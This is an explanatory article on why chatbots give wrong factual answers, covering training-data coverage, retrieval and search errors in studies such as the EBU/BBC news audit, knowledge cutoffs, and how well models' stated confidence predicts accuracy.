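If models often fail to recall facts they have stored, then how often the training data mentions something can't predict errors very accurately. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this. They counted how often each question's runs of one to five tokens appeared in RedPajama's training text and averaged the counts. They also counted key phrases that GPT-4o had picked out. On questions that the models had to answer from memory, these counts predicted errors with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

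The average counts for right and wrong answers differ by more than chance would explain, but the two groups overlap so much that a question's count is a poor guide to whether the model will answer it correctly. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the counts had no measurable relation to accuracy.

Counting the words of the answer also had a drawback. Very frequent answers were often wrong because they tended to be stock phrases. More common answers tended to be right more often only below a certain frequency.

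Token probabilities detected errors better than the counts did. Adding the counts to them seemed to help most on the version of Natural Questions, where a detector that used both was 73% accurate. A simpler detector that only checked whether the token probability was above a cut-off was 64% accurate there, and guessing would score 50%, so the gain from adding the counts was about nine points. The counts also helped catch a fault unrelated to coverage, in which, instead of answering, the model printed the label that introduces a question.

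The counts include only exact matches, so they leave out statements of the same fact in other words. In the Natural Questions set, 44% of the five-token runs never occur in the training text. Many of these aren't obscure, such as "asked king to send him". Models regularly handle wording that isn't in their training text, so the absence of a phrase doesn't show that the fact is absent.

A count of zero is more informative when it concerns a pair of names. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) describes a system that checks whether the two names in a model's statement ever appear together in the training text, and treats the statement as a likely hallucination if they don't. The statement may still be wrong if they do. For example, a model might claim that someone directed a film she only produced, and many documents would mention both her and the film. Such errors, where the names are related but not in the way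 the model states, made up about 59–68% of the hallucinations that the check missed.

So poor coverage is a stronger reason to doubt an answer than good coverage is to trust it. If no document connects the schoolteacher with the choir, the model has had nothing to learn the date from, but even when thousands of documents connect two names, it may still fail to recall the fact or confuse one relation with another.

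### When frequent text misleads

The training text can also be wrong, and frequent repetition may then make a model's answers worse. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people answer falsely because of common misconceptions about subjects such as health, law and finance. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although accuracy rises with size on most other tasks. Lin and colleagues note that this would be expected if models learn false answers by imitating their training text. They suggested that training models on goals other than imitation would help more than making them larger.

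These results are for GPT-3 and other models of its time, and the comparison with people has since reversed on at least one set of misconceptions. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that people were more inclined than the models to believe myths from a well-known book on the subject, such as that people are either left-brained or right-brained and that handwriting reveals personality. The web contains both text that spreads these myths and text that debunks them, so a user who finds thousands of pages about handwriting and personality can't tell from their number which side a model will repeat.

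Even accurate text can mislead a model if it mentions one thing much more often than another. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) sets out a framework that estimates how strongly training text favours pairing an entity with a topic. It multiplies the entity's share of all mentions by the share of its mentions that concern the topic. Suppose a collection mentions Thomas Edison 900 times and Joseph Swan, an English inventor of the light bulb, 100 times. If 10% of Edison's mentions and 60% of Swan's concern light bulbs, the products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for Edison and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for Swan. Edison's is higher, even though light bulbs make up a much larger share of what people write about Swan. If a user then asks which inventor demonstrated a light bulb in Newcastle, the place points to Swan, but the model may take what the paper calls a shortcut, following the more frequent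 pairing and answering Edison.

### Facts with more than one documented account

When sources disagree, a model may give only the better-covered account. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions that documents answer differently. For example, one web page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. The questions come from web pages that the usual quality filters would remove from training data, but Pan and colleagues kept only those for which independent, authoritative sources supported both answers. They then asked 32 models the questions without giving the models any documents.

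| Model | Both accounts | Only one | Neither, or an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 (2B) | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The strongest models almost always gave at least one of the two documented answers, but left out the other on nearly half of the questions. On 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both. Reasoning before answering raised the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen 3.5 models. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which a model, while reasoning, treated one account as the consensus and dropped the other.

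To see how coverage affects this, they counted the documents that support each account in a public web collection. When the more common account had one standard deviation more support, models failed outright 10 percentage points less often but gave only one account 14 points more often. When the less common account had more support, complete answers were 15 points more frequent. Models were thus more likely to recall some answer when there was more text on a subject, but more likely to report the disagreement only when there was more text on the minority view.

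These are associations, and the collection may differ from the models' training data. An incomplete answer also isn't necessarily false. Mother Teresa was born on only one day, so a model that gives a single date may well be right. But the user won't learn that sources disagree about the date, however famous the person is.

### False statements that models learn from their own output

Some errors come from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, rather than from documents. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and training makes its successful attempts more probable. Success usually depends only on the final answer, so if that answer is right, training reinforces the whole attempt, including any false statements in the thinking before it.

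Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that writes in its thinking that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes this back, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". They tested whether such statements stay in the model:

1. They trained six open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and on questions about a collection of stories and articles.
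2. They picked out false statements from the thinking in attempts that ended in a right answer.
3. They turned each false statement into the supposed answer to a multiple-choice question.
4. They compared how often the model chose the false statement before and after training on that attempt.

On average, the models chose these false statements 4.8 percentage points more often afterwards, compared with 0.2 points for false statements from questions that weren't part of the training. The models learned statements they had retracted about as strongly as the rest. They also chose "none of the above" 7 points less often on average when it was the correct option.

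The effect was strongest for the hardest questions, perhaps because of how training weights the attempts. The usual method subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. A single correct attempt out of eight gets a weight of about 2.6, while seven correct attempts get about 0.4 each. Training therefore reinforces a false statement much more strongly when it appears in a rare correct attempt.

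An increase of five points is modest, and choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. But the models also assigned a higher probability to writing these statements, and the effect persisted through a second round of training. The same kind of training also improved the models' accuracy on new questions, by about 3% on TriviaQA and 9% on the stories and articles, so it did more good than harm to their final answers. Commercial chatbots may differ, since companies don't publish full training details. Where the effect occurs, a user can't detect it by looking up how often a fact appears on the web, because the false statement came from the model.

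### Answers that a model works out

How well the training data covers an answer matters much less when a model can work the answer out from the question. The product of 48,317 and 2,906 is unlikely to appear in any document, but a model can calculate it step by step. Atmakuru and Goyal describe a model that miscounts the letter *r* in "raspberry", then goes through the word again and gets the right number. The model can catch this mistake by rechecking the word in the question, but a question about someone's birthday contains nothing to check a date against.

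The same kind of thinking affects mathematics and recall questions differently. In mathematics, each step should follow from the last, and a reader can check whether it does. In recall, according to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, the right reasoning is whatever brings out the memory, so it needn't be logical or even make sense to a person. A convincing chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence for a remembered fact than for a calculation.

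A model can sometimes infer a fact it hasn't stored. In the Google and Technion team's example, a model that hasn't encoded where the band Oasis played its first concert might still reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club that put on new bands, and conclude that the concert was there. The conclusion happens to be true, but the same reasoning would fit any other Manchester club that booked new bands. The team regards inferred answers like this as less reliable than recalled ones.

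Many questions need both memory and calculation. To work out how many years passed between the founding of a village choir and the fall of the Berlin Wall, a model needs two dates and a subtraction. The user can easily check the subtraction, but the result will still be wrong if the model has made up the choir's founding date.

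## Answers that come from a search rather than from memory

Many chatbots can search the web as well as answer from memory. For a model to recall when a village choir was founded, the date would probably have to appear many times in its training data. If a parish newsletter that gives the date is online, a chatbot that can search only has to find that page, and its answer may be right even though the training data hardly mentions the choir.

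In what researchers call retrieval, a program finds text that seems relevant and adds it to the question, and the model writes its answer from both. Uploading a document has a similar effect, except that the user chooses the text.

### Where errors enter

Many examples of what can go wrong come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news, and their journalists checked the answers.

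A chatbot first has to decide whether to search. If it skips a search it needed, it answers from memory, and the answer may be out of date. When Dutch journalists asked Gemini in late May 2025 who the Pope was, it named Francis, who had died in April. It cited no source and suggested looking for articles about him on the broadcaster's website.

If the chatbot does search, the model turns the question into search terms. A query that names the choir's village but not its county may bring up a choir in another village of the same name.

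The system then picks pages from the results. Copilot claimed that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. Better pages may be unavailable to the chatbot. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, found in *Revealed* that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC when it tested them on news questions, partly because the BBC has tried to block AI companies from using its content. ChatGPT used the Guardian, which has a licensing agreement, in 58% of its answers.

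The model then writes an answer from the pages, and it can misread them. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods including "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

The links can be wrong too. Some led to pages that did not contain the claim, and Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced plausible links to pages that did not exist. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Flemish broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but it referred to only three of them, and one of the others was a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak.

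Uploading a document avoids the errors of searching, but the model can still misread the text.

### A system that searched only for unpopular subjects

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built a system that automatically applied a version of the proposal. It answered from memory when a question's subject was popular and looked the answer up when it was not.

PopQA is a set of about 14,000 questions designed to find out where a model's memory fails. The questions come from facts in the database Wikidata, sampled and fitted into 16 templates, such as who directed a given film or in what city a given person was born. Each subject's popularity was measured by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. The strongest of the ten models tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular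 subjects.

They then had a retrieval program add one paragraph from Wikipedia to each question. For GPT-3 the results were:

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped and 14% of the cases where it did harm. Most of the benefit came on unpopular subjects. On popular ones, the model could often answer correctly without retrieval, so a bad paragraph could only make the answer wrong.

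Mallen and colleagues therefore set a popularity threshold for each of the 16 types of question, using a separate set of questions to find the threshold that gave the most right answers. The system retrieved a paragraph for questions below the threshold and relied on memory for those above it. The best version got 46.5% right, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike, and the approach could halve the cost of using GPT-3.

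A perfect rule for choosing between the two answer columns in the table would have scored 24 + 10 + 17 = 51%, while always retrieving scored 41%. The threshold therefore achieved roughly half the possible gain. The comparison is loose, because in the best version GPT-3 wrote a background paragraph before answering from memory. But it fits the other evidence that popularity is a useful but imprecise guide.

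The right threshold also depended on the model and the type of question. Small models did best when they retrieved information for almost every question. Popularity made little difference on questions about which country something is in, perhaps because models could often guess the answer from the name. A user who wanted to apply the rule would need a different threshold for each chatbot and each kind of fact.

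PopQA's facts, such as birthplaces and film directors, also rarely change. A popularity threshold would do badly on a question like "Who is the Pope?", because the subject is so famous that the model would answer from memory, and that answer could be out of date.

Current chatbots generally let the model decide whether to search, and it writes either a search query or an answer. Companies train or instruct it to search when the answer may have changed. For Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, a version of Gemini instead writes from retrieved pages, and Google's systems decide whether to show the overview. Google says an overview appears when it would add something to the ordinary results and the systems have high confidence in its quality. It says overviews appear less often on sensitive or fast-changing topics.

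Google doesn't publish its exact criteria for showing AI Overviews. To see when they appear, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Overviews appeared for 65% of searches worded as questions and 9.5% of the rest. They appeared for 40% of science searches and 7.5% of politics searches.

### Events after the training cutoff

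Even a famous event is missing from a model's parameters if it happened after the training cutoff, the date when the training text ends. Testing and further training usually delay the model's release by months, and people may then use it for a year or more. Coverage of the last few months before the cutoff is probably also thin, because people keep writing about an event for years.

When a fact changes, good coverage can make a model more likely to be wrong. From March 2013 to April 2025, accurate documents identified Francis as the current pope. A model trained on them would learn that answer very well and would still favour it after he died. In the EBU and BBC study, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him. Counting documents about the papacy would only have shown how well the models had learned the old answer.

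A search can supply a current answer, but turning on search doesn't guarantee one. In an informal test, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* found that Claude correctly described a feature of Apple's latest phone software but named the iPhone 17 as the newest iPhone after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. A user should therefore ask whether the answer could have changed since the model's training cutoff before considering how well the training data covers the subject.

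### How often search-assisted answers are wrong

The EBU and BBC journalists rated 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions and found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, while 20% had significant issues with accuracy. Gemini had sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, three times the next-highest rate, but all four chatbots had accuracy issues in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

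These figures count missing context as well as false statements. The raters worked for news organisations, which have a stake in how chatbots use their material. Each question asked the chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which may have led Gemini to credit broadcasters with claims they had not made. Companies have since replaced the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

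Chatbots had the most trouble with questions about famous events. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. News outlets covered the earthquake heavily, but the death toll kept changing, so many outdated figures remained online.

The BBC had run a smaller test about six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). A Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results (Markowska, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, 2026).

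The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested newer chatbots for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, asking Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were generally right and resisted well-established falsehoods, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. But some answered the same question differently on different days. When asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several said 2022 on some days and on others correctly said 2025, when the women's team won the European title. A model's training data doesn't change from one day to the next, so coverage can't explain this. The cause might be different search results or the randomness in how models generate text.

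Gemini also made a mistake with a recent figure. Full Fact asked it how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini took the total up to August 1 (14,526), subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July and answered 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result wrongly included the arrivals on August 1.

Two groups tested chatbots before the American elections of November 2026 and reported different error rates. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, tested seven chatbots and search tools in October on real voters' questions. It found a clear factual error in 5.1% of all answers, and outdated or inaccurate information in 13.9% of answers about how to vote, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The company Forum AI tested eight models and found at least one factual error in almost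 40% of answers. The news agency AFP, which reported that result, did not give the number of questions or the scoring method, according to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026). The IFPG figure therefore deserves more weight, though the true rate depends on what counts as an error.

In Forum AI's test, too, the chatbots did worse on questions about how to vote than on questions about the candidates. American elections are among the best-covered subjects, but deadlines differ between states and old pages stay online. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3 as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline.

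People would not necessarily do better with an ordinary search engine. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

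### Whether the cited pages support the claims

Xu and colleagues also measured how faithfully Google's overviews reflect the pages they cite. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. Two people checked a sample of 100 comparisons and agreed with the model on 98.

| Cited pages | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
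| Support the claim clearly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (one page gave that time for 2025) |
| Disagree with one another | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page gave 2023) |
| Contradict it | 2.7% | Artemis II would orbit the Moon (the plan was to loop around it without entering orbit) |
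| Do not mention it | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows add up to 11% of claims. The researchers' university describes this as an upper limit (WashU, 2026), because the team couldn't collect the text of many cited posts and videos, and some pages may have changed before the team saved them. But overviews contain about 13 claims on average, so even a low rate of unsupported claims affects many of them, and only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim.

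The sites that Google's overviews cited were more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results, scoring 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the quality of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims. A user who recognises a respected newspaper among the links still doesn't know whether the overview reports it correctly. The audit also compared claims only with the cited pages, so a claim that matched an inaccurate page would still have counted as supported.

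In an earlier study, from May 2026, Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. This finding needs independent confirmation because Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

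### How much training data coverage still matters

Zhang and colleagues' word counts suggest that training data coverage matters little when a chatbot is given the right text. Coverage still matters indirectly, because a fact that is rare in the training data is usually rare on the web too, though a search may need only one good page. If no page gives the choir's founding date, the search may return pages about other choirs, and the model may take a date from one of them.

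A separate trial by Full Fact shows how much chatbots' answers can depend on what is online at the time. Over five months, the charity asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors. Most of the models it asked, for example, accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Some chatbots corrected themselves within days, often citing Full Fact's articles. Those articles were too new to be in the models' training data, so the improvement must have come from the web.

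Trust in a searched answer should depend mainly on whether the pages are reliable and recent, and whether the chatbot has reported them correctly. How well the chatbot searches may matter more than the topic. In the IFPG study, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors.

Users can also find it hard to tell whether the chatbot used a source at all. In the EBU and BBC study, 54% of Gemini's answers credited a source in a way that was wrong or impossible to check, often by naming a broadcaster without linking to it. If an answer links to the parish newsletter, the user can open it and look for the choir's date. But only 4% of people in a survey of 27 markets say they often or always click through from chatbots to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust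 remains low*.

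## How well a model's stated confidence predicts its accuracy

People seldom check a chatbot's sources, and an answer from memory has none to check. It would be easier for users if the chatbot stated how likely each answer is to be right. If that figure were reliable, users would have little need to consider how well the training data covers the topic. Someone who knows that the date given for a choir's founding has a 40% chance of being right doesn't need to wonder how many documents mention the choir.

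### Three signals of confidence

Researchers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from what it states, or from how often it repeats an answer.

To get one figure for a whole answer, researchers combine the probabilities of its tokens. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) take the average in *Popular but Wrong*. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability of the chosen letter. This takes almost no extra computation, but the figure applies to one wording of a claim rather than to the claim itself. If a model divides its probability among "1989", "In 1989" and "November 1989", each wording gets a modest figure although all three give the same year. Kumaran (2026) explains in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the method also works less well for models that think before answering, because their uncertainty is spread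 over the thinking and the probability of the final answer is often close to 1 by the time they write it.

Anyone can get a model's stated confidence by asking for it, either with the question or after the answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model receives its own earlier answer and picks one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Another method, P(True), has the model estimate the probability that a proposed answer is true.

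Researchers measure agreement by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers match. This works because models generate words partly at random, so an answer with weak support tends to change between attempts. The method takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

Chatbot users normally see only the text of an answer, which may include a confidence percentage if they ask for one. Otherwise they have to judge the model's confidence from hedges such as "probably" and from refusals. They can also ask the same question in several new conversations and check whether the answers agree, though few are likely to bother.

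### The Brier score

The Brier score measures the accuracy of confidence figures from any of these sources. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. For an answer given with 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

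This way of scoring favours honest figures. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so stating *q* gives the best average score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term doesn't depend on the stated confidence. It is largest when *q* is one-half and shrinks as the answer becomes more certain to be right or wrong.

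The four invented models from the discussion of calibration, each right on 60 of 100 questions, would score as follows:

| Model | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 points | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B | none | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| C | none | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| D | 15 points | 0.71 | 0.22 |

Model D has a better Brier score than Model C, even though only C is calibrated, because D's confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score therefore reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it also improves with accuracy. One way to account for accuracy is to compare the score with accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is what a model would score if it gave its average accuracy as its confidence for every answer, as Model C does. A model that scores worse than this would improve its score by doing the same.

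### Calibration before and after post-training

In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the token probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were badly calibrated on factual questions.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, provided the questions were in the right format. For open questions, they had the models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct, which they called P(True). These estimates were encouraging on a wide range of tasks.

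*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's confidence predicted its accuracy better than GPT-3.5's did on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. Confidence was measured as the probability the model gave to the option it chose. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

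According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people rate highly, makes their calibration worse even when it makes them more accurate.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers an explanation for why some kinds of training make a model's confidence less reliable. Next-word prediction uses a proper scoring rule, which means a base model scores best when its probabilities match the actual frequencies in the text. Rewarding preferred replies doesn't encourage this match. The study compared three versions of Mistral 7B, counting answers with the same meaning as one answer. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a third, also trained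 on comparisons between better and worse replies, was significantly miscalibrated. Size made little difference among base models, and even those with under 1 billion parameters were well calibrated.

Base models' good calibration is of limited use to chatbot users, since companies post-train nearly all chatbots. Companies have also stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The evidence on current models comes mostly from outside researchers, who usually have only the models' stated confidence to work with.

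### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each question had four options, and the model had to give a letter and a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right. The models went through the whole set three times. There were 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table;
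- calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer;
- exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel;
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

The table shows six of the models and a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The fourth column, calculated from accuracy, gives the score each would get by stating their own average accuracy as their confidence on every question.

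| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for a constant figure | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 8.6 points |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 6.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 6.9 points |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 5.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 19.8 points |
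| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 9.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 34.4 points |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. By the Brier score this is thin, since it ties with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places and the scores vary by more than that between runs. The calibration errors support the claim better, and so does the comparison with a constant figure. Opus 4.6 improved on the constant by 0.08 and Gemini by 0.04, so Opus's figures added more to what its accuracy alone would give. The volunteer's figures added more still.

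The difference between accuracy and calibration is clearer in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both were right about 69% of the time, but Gemini's calibration error was twice Claude's, and its stated confidence was no more useful than giving 69% for every answer.

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, which is what someone would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. This is partly because the Brier score is better when errors are predictable, and a random guesser is reliably wrong three times in four. A model that always stated 70% and was right 70% of the time would score 0.21, which is also worse than the guesser. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 clearly scored worse than they would have by stating their own overall accuracy as their confidence every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same.

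Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with standard or high thinking effort than with low. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models, had the worst score. Its stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and answers in the upper range were often wrong.

The unknowable questions are the most relevant to coverage, because the training data presumably contains nothing about the kiosk. The models tended to state about 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess. So stated confidence can reflect a complete lack of coverage, at least when the question is so odd that a documented answer is very unlikely. (The better models were right well over a quarter of the time, perhaps because the options contained hints, though the volunteer managed only 28%.) A question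 about a village choir looks more ordinary, and its wording doesn't show that the answer is missing from the training data.

The test has other limits. One person wrote all the questions and keeps them private, so models cannot train on them, but no one else can check them. The questions are all in English, and few resemble what people usually ask a chatbot.

### The best results for stated confidence

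Ordinary factual questions gave much better results in a small study from September 2026. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 questions from TriviaQA, without options to choose from, and compared three signals. They dropped one question with a disputed answer. On the other 99, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was:

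| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three repeated answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

If these figures hold up, stated confidence predicts accuracy far better than coverage does. The comparable figures for coverage in earlier tests were between about 0.5 and 0.7. Stated confidence was also well calibrated, with errors of about 3 and 5 points.

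The figures for agreement were lower because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight appeared in all three repetitions, including a wrong account of where the ambulance originated. A chatbot that has learned a common misconception will usually repeat it when asked again.

But the two models gave only 17 wrong answers between them, which is very few to calculate from. They got over 90% of the questions right, and the ones they missed may have been so much harder than the rest that almost any signal would have picked them out. Meyer and colleagues also corrected the answer key by hand, but only where it had marked an answer wrong. The key needed correcting, since it credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. The corrections removed cases in which a confident, correct answer had been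 marked wrong, but any wrong answers that the key had accepted still counted as correct.

P(True), the model's probability that its answer is correct, also depended on how the researchers asked for it. They kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in two other ways, once in different words and once as the probability of being wrong. The new figures differed from the original P(True) by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers moved from one side of 80% to the other. A user who checked every answer below 80% would therefore check a somewhat different set of answers depending on the wording.

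Long answers are harder to assess because they contain many claims. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence figure for every claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, which had an average confidence of 92%, and contradicted five, which had an average of 83%. The false claims had lower confidence on average, but a figure of 83% would give readers little reason to doubt them.

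### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, presents the strongest case against reading a model's stated confidence as its chance of being right. In the first stage of the experiment, a model answered a question and then, in a separate step, stated its confidence. In the second stage, it received its answer again and had to either commit to it, which meant an imaginary user would see it, or abstain. The model had no information about the second stage until that stage began. Kumaran could then test whether the stated confidence better predicted if the answer was right or if the model would commit to it.

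The study tested eight models on question sets that ranged from general knowledge to expert exams. The models included GPT-4o, Google's open models Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, and four models that think before answering, such as Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and wording, stated confidence predicted the decision to commit to an answer better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

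Stated confidence was also a weak predictor of correctness in absolute terms. In the four models that answered without thinking, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Its highest AUROC across all eight models was 0.77. On hard questions, stated confidence, the only one of these measures that users can ask for, was often little better at predicting correctness than how well the training data covers the subject, though this compares results from different questions and models.

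Part of the result could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some cut-off. Its confidence would then predict abstention very well, even if it were a genuine but imprecise estimate of being right. To rule this out, Kumaran took the four models that answered without thinking and removed from their stated confidence whatever it shared with token probabilities, the best available measure of the evidence for an answer. What remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

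This doesn't fully settle the matter, because a random error in a model's estimate could affect both the figure it states and its later decision whether to abstain. The remainder would then consist of that error, and it would predict abstention but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. The difference between the two explanations matters little to a user, because under either one, part of the stated figure is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

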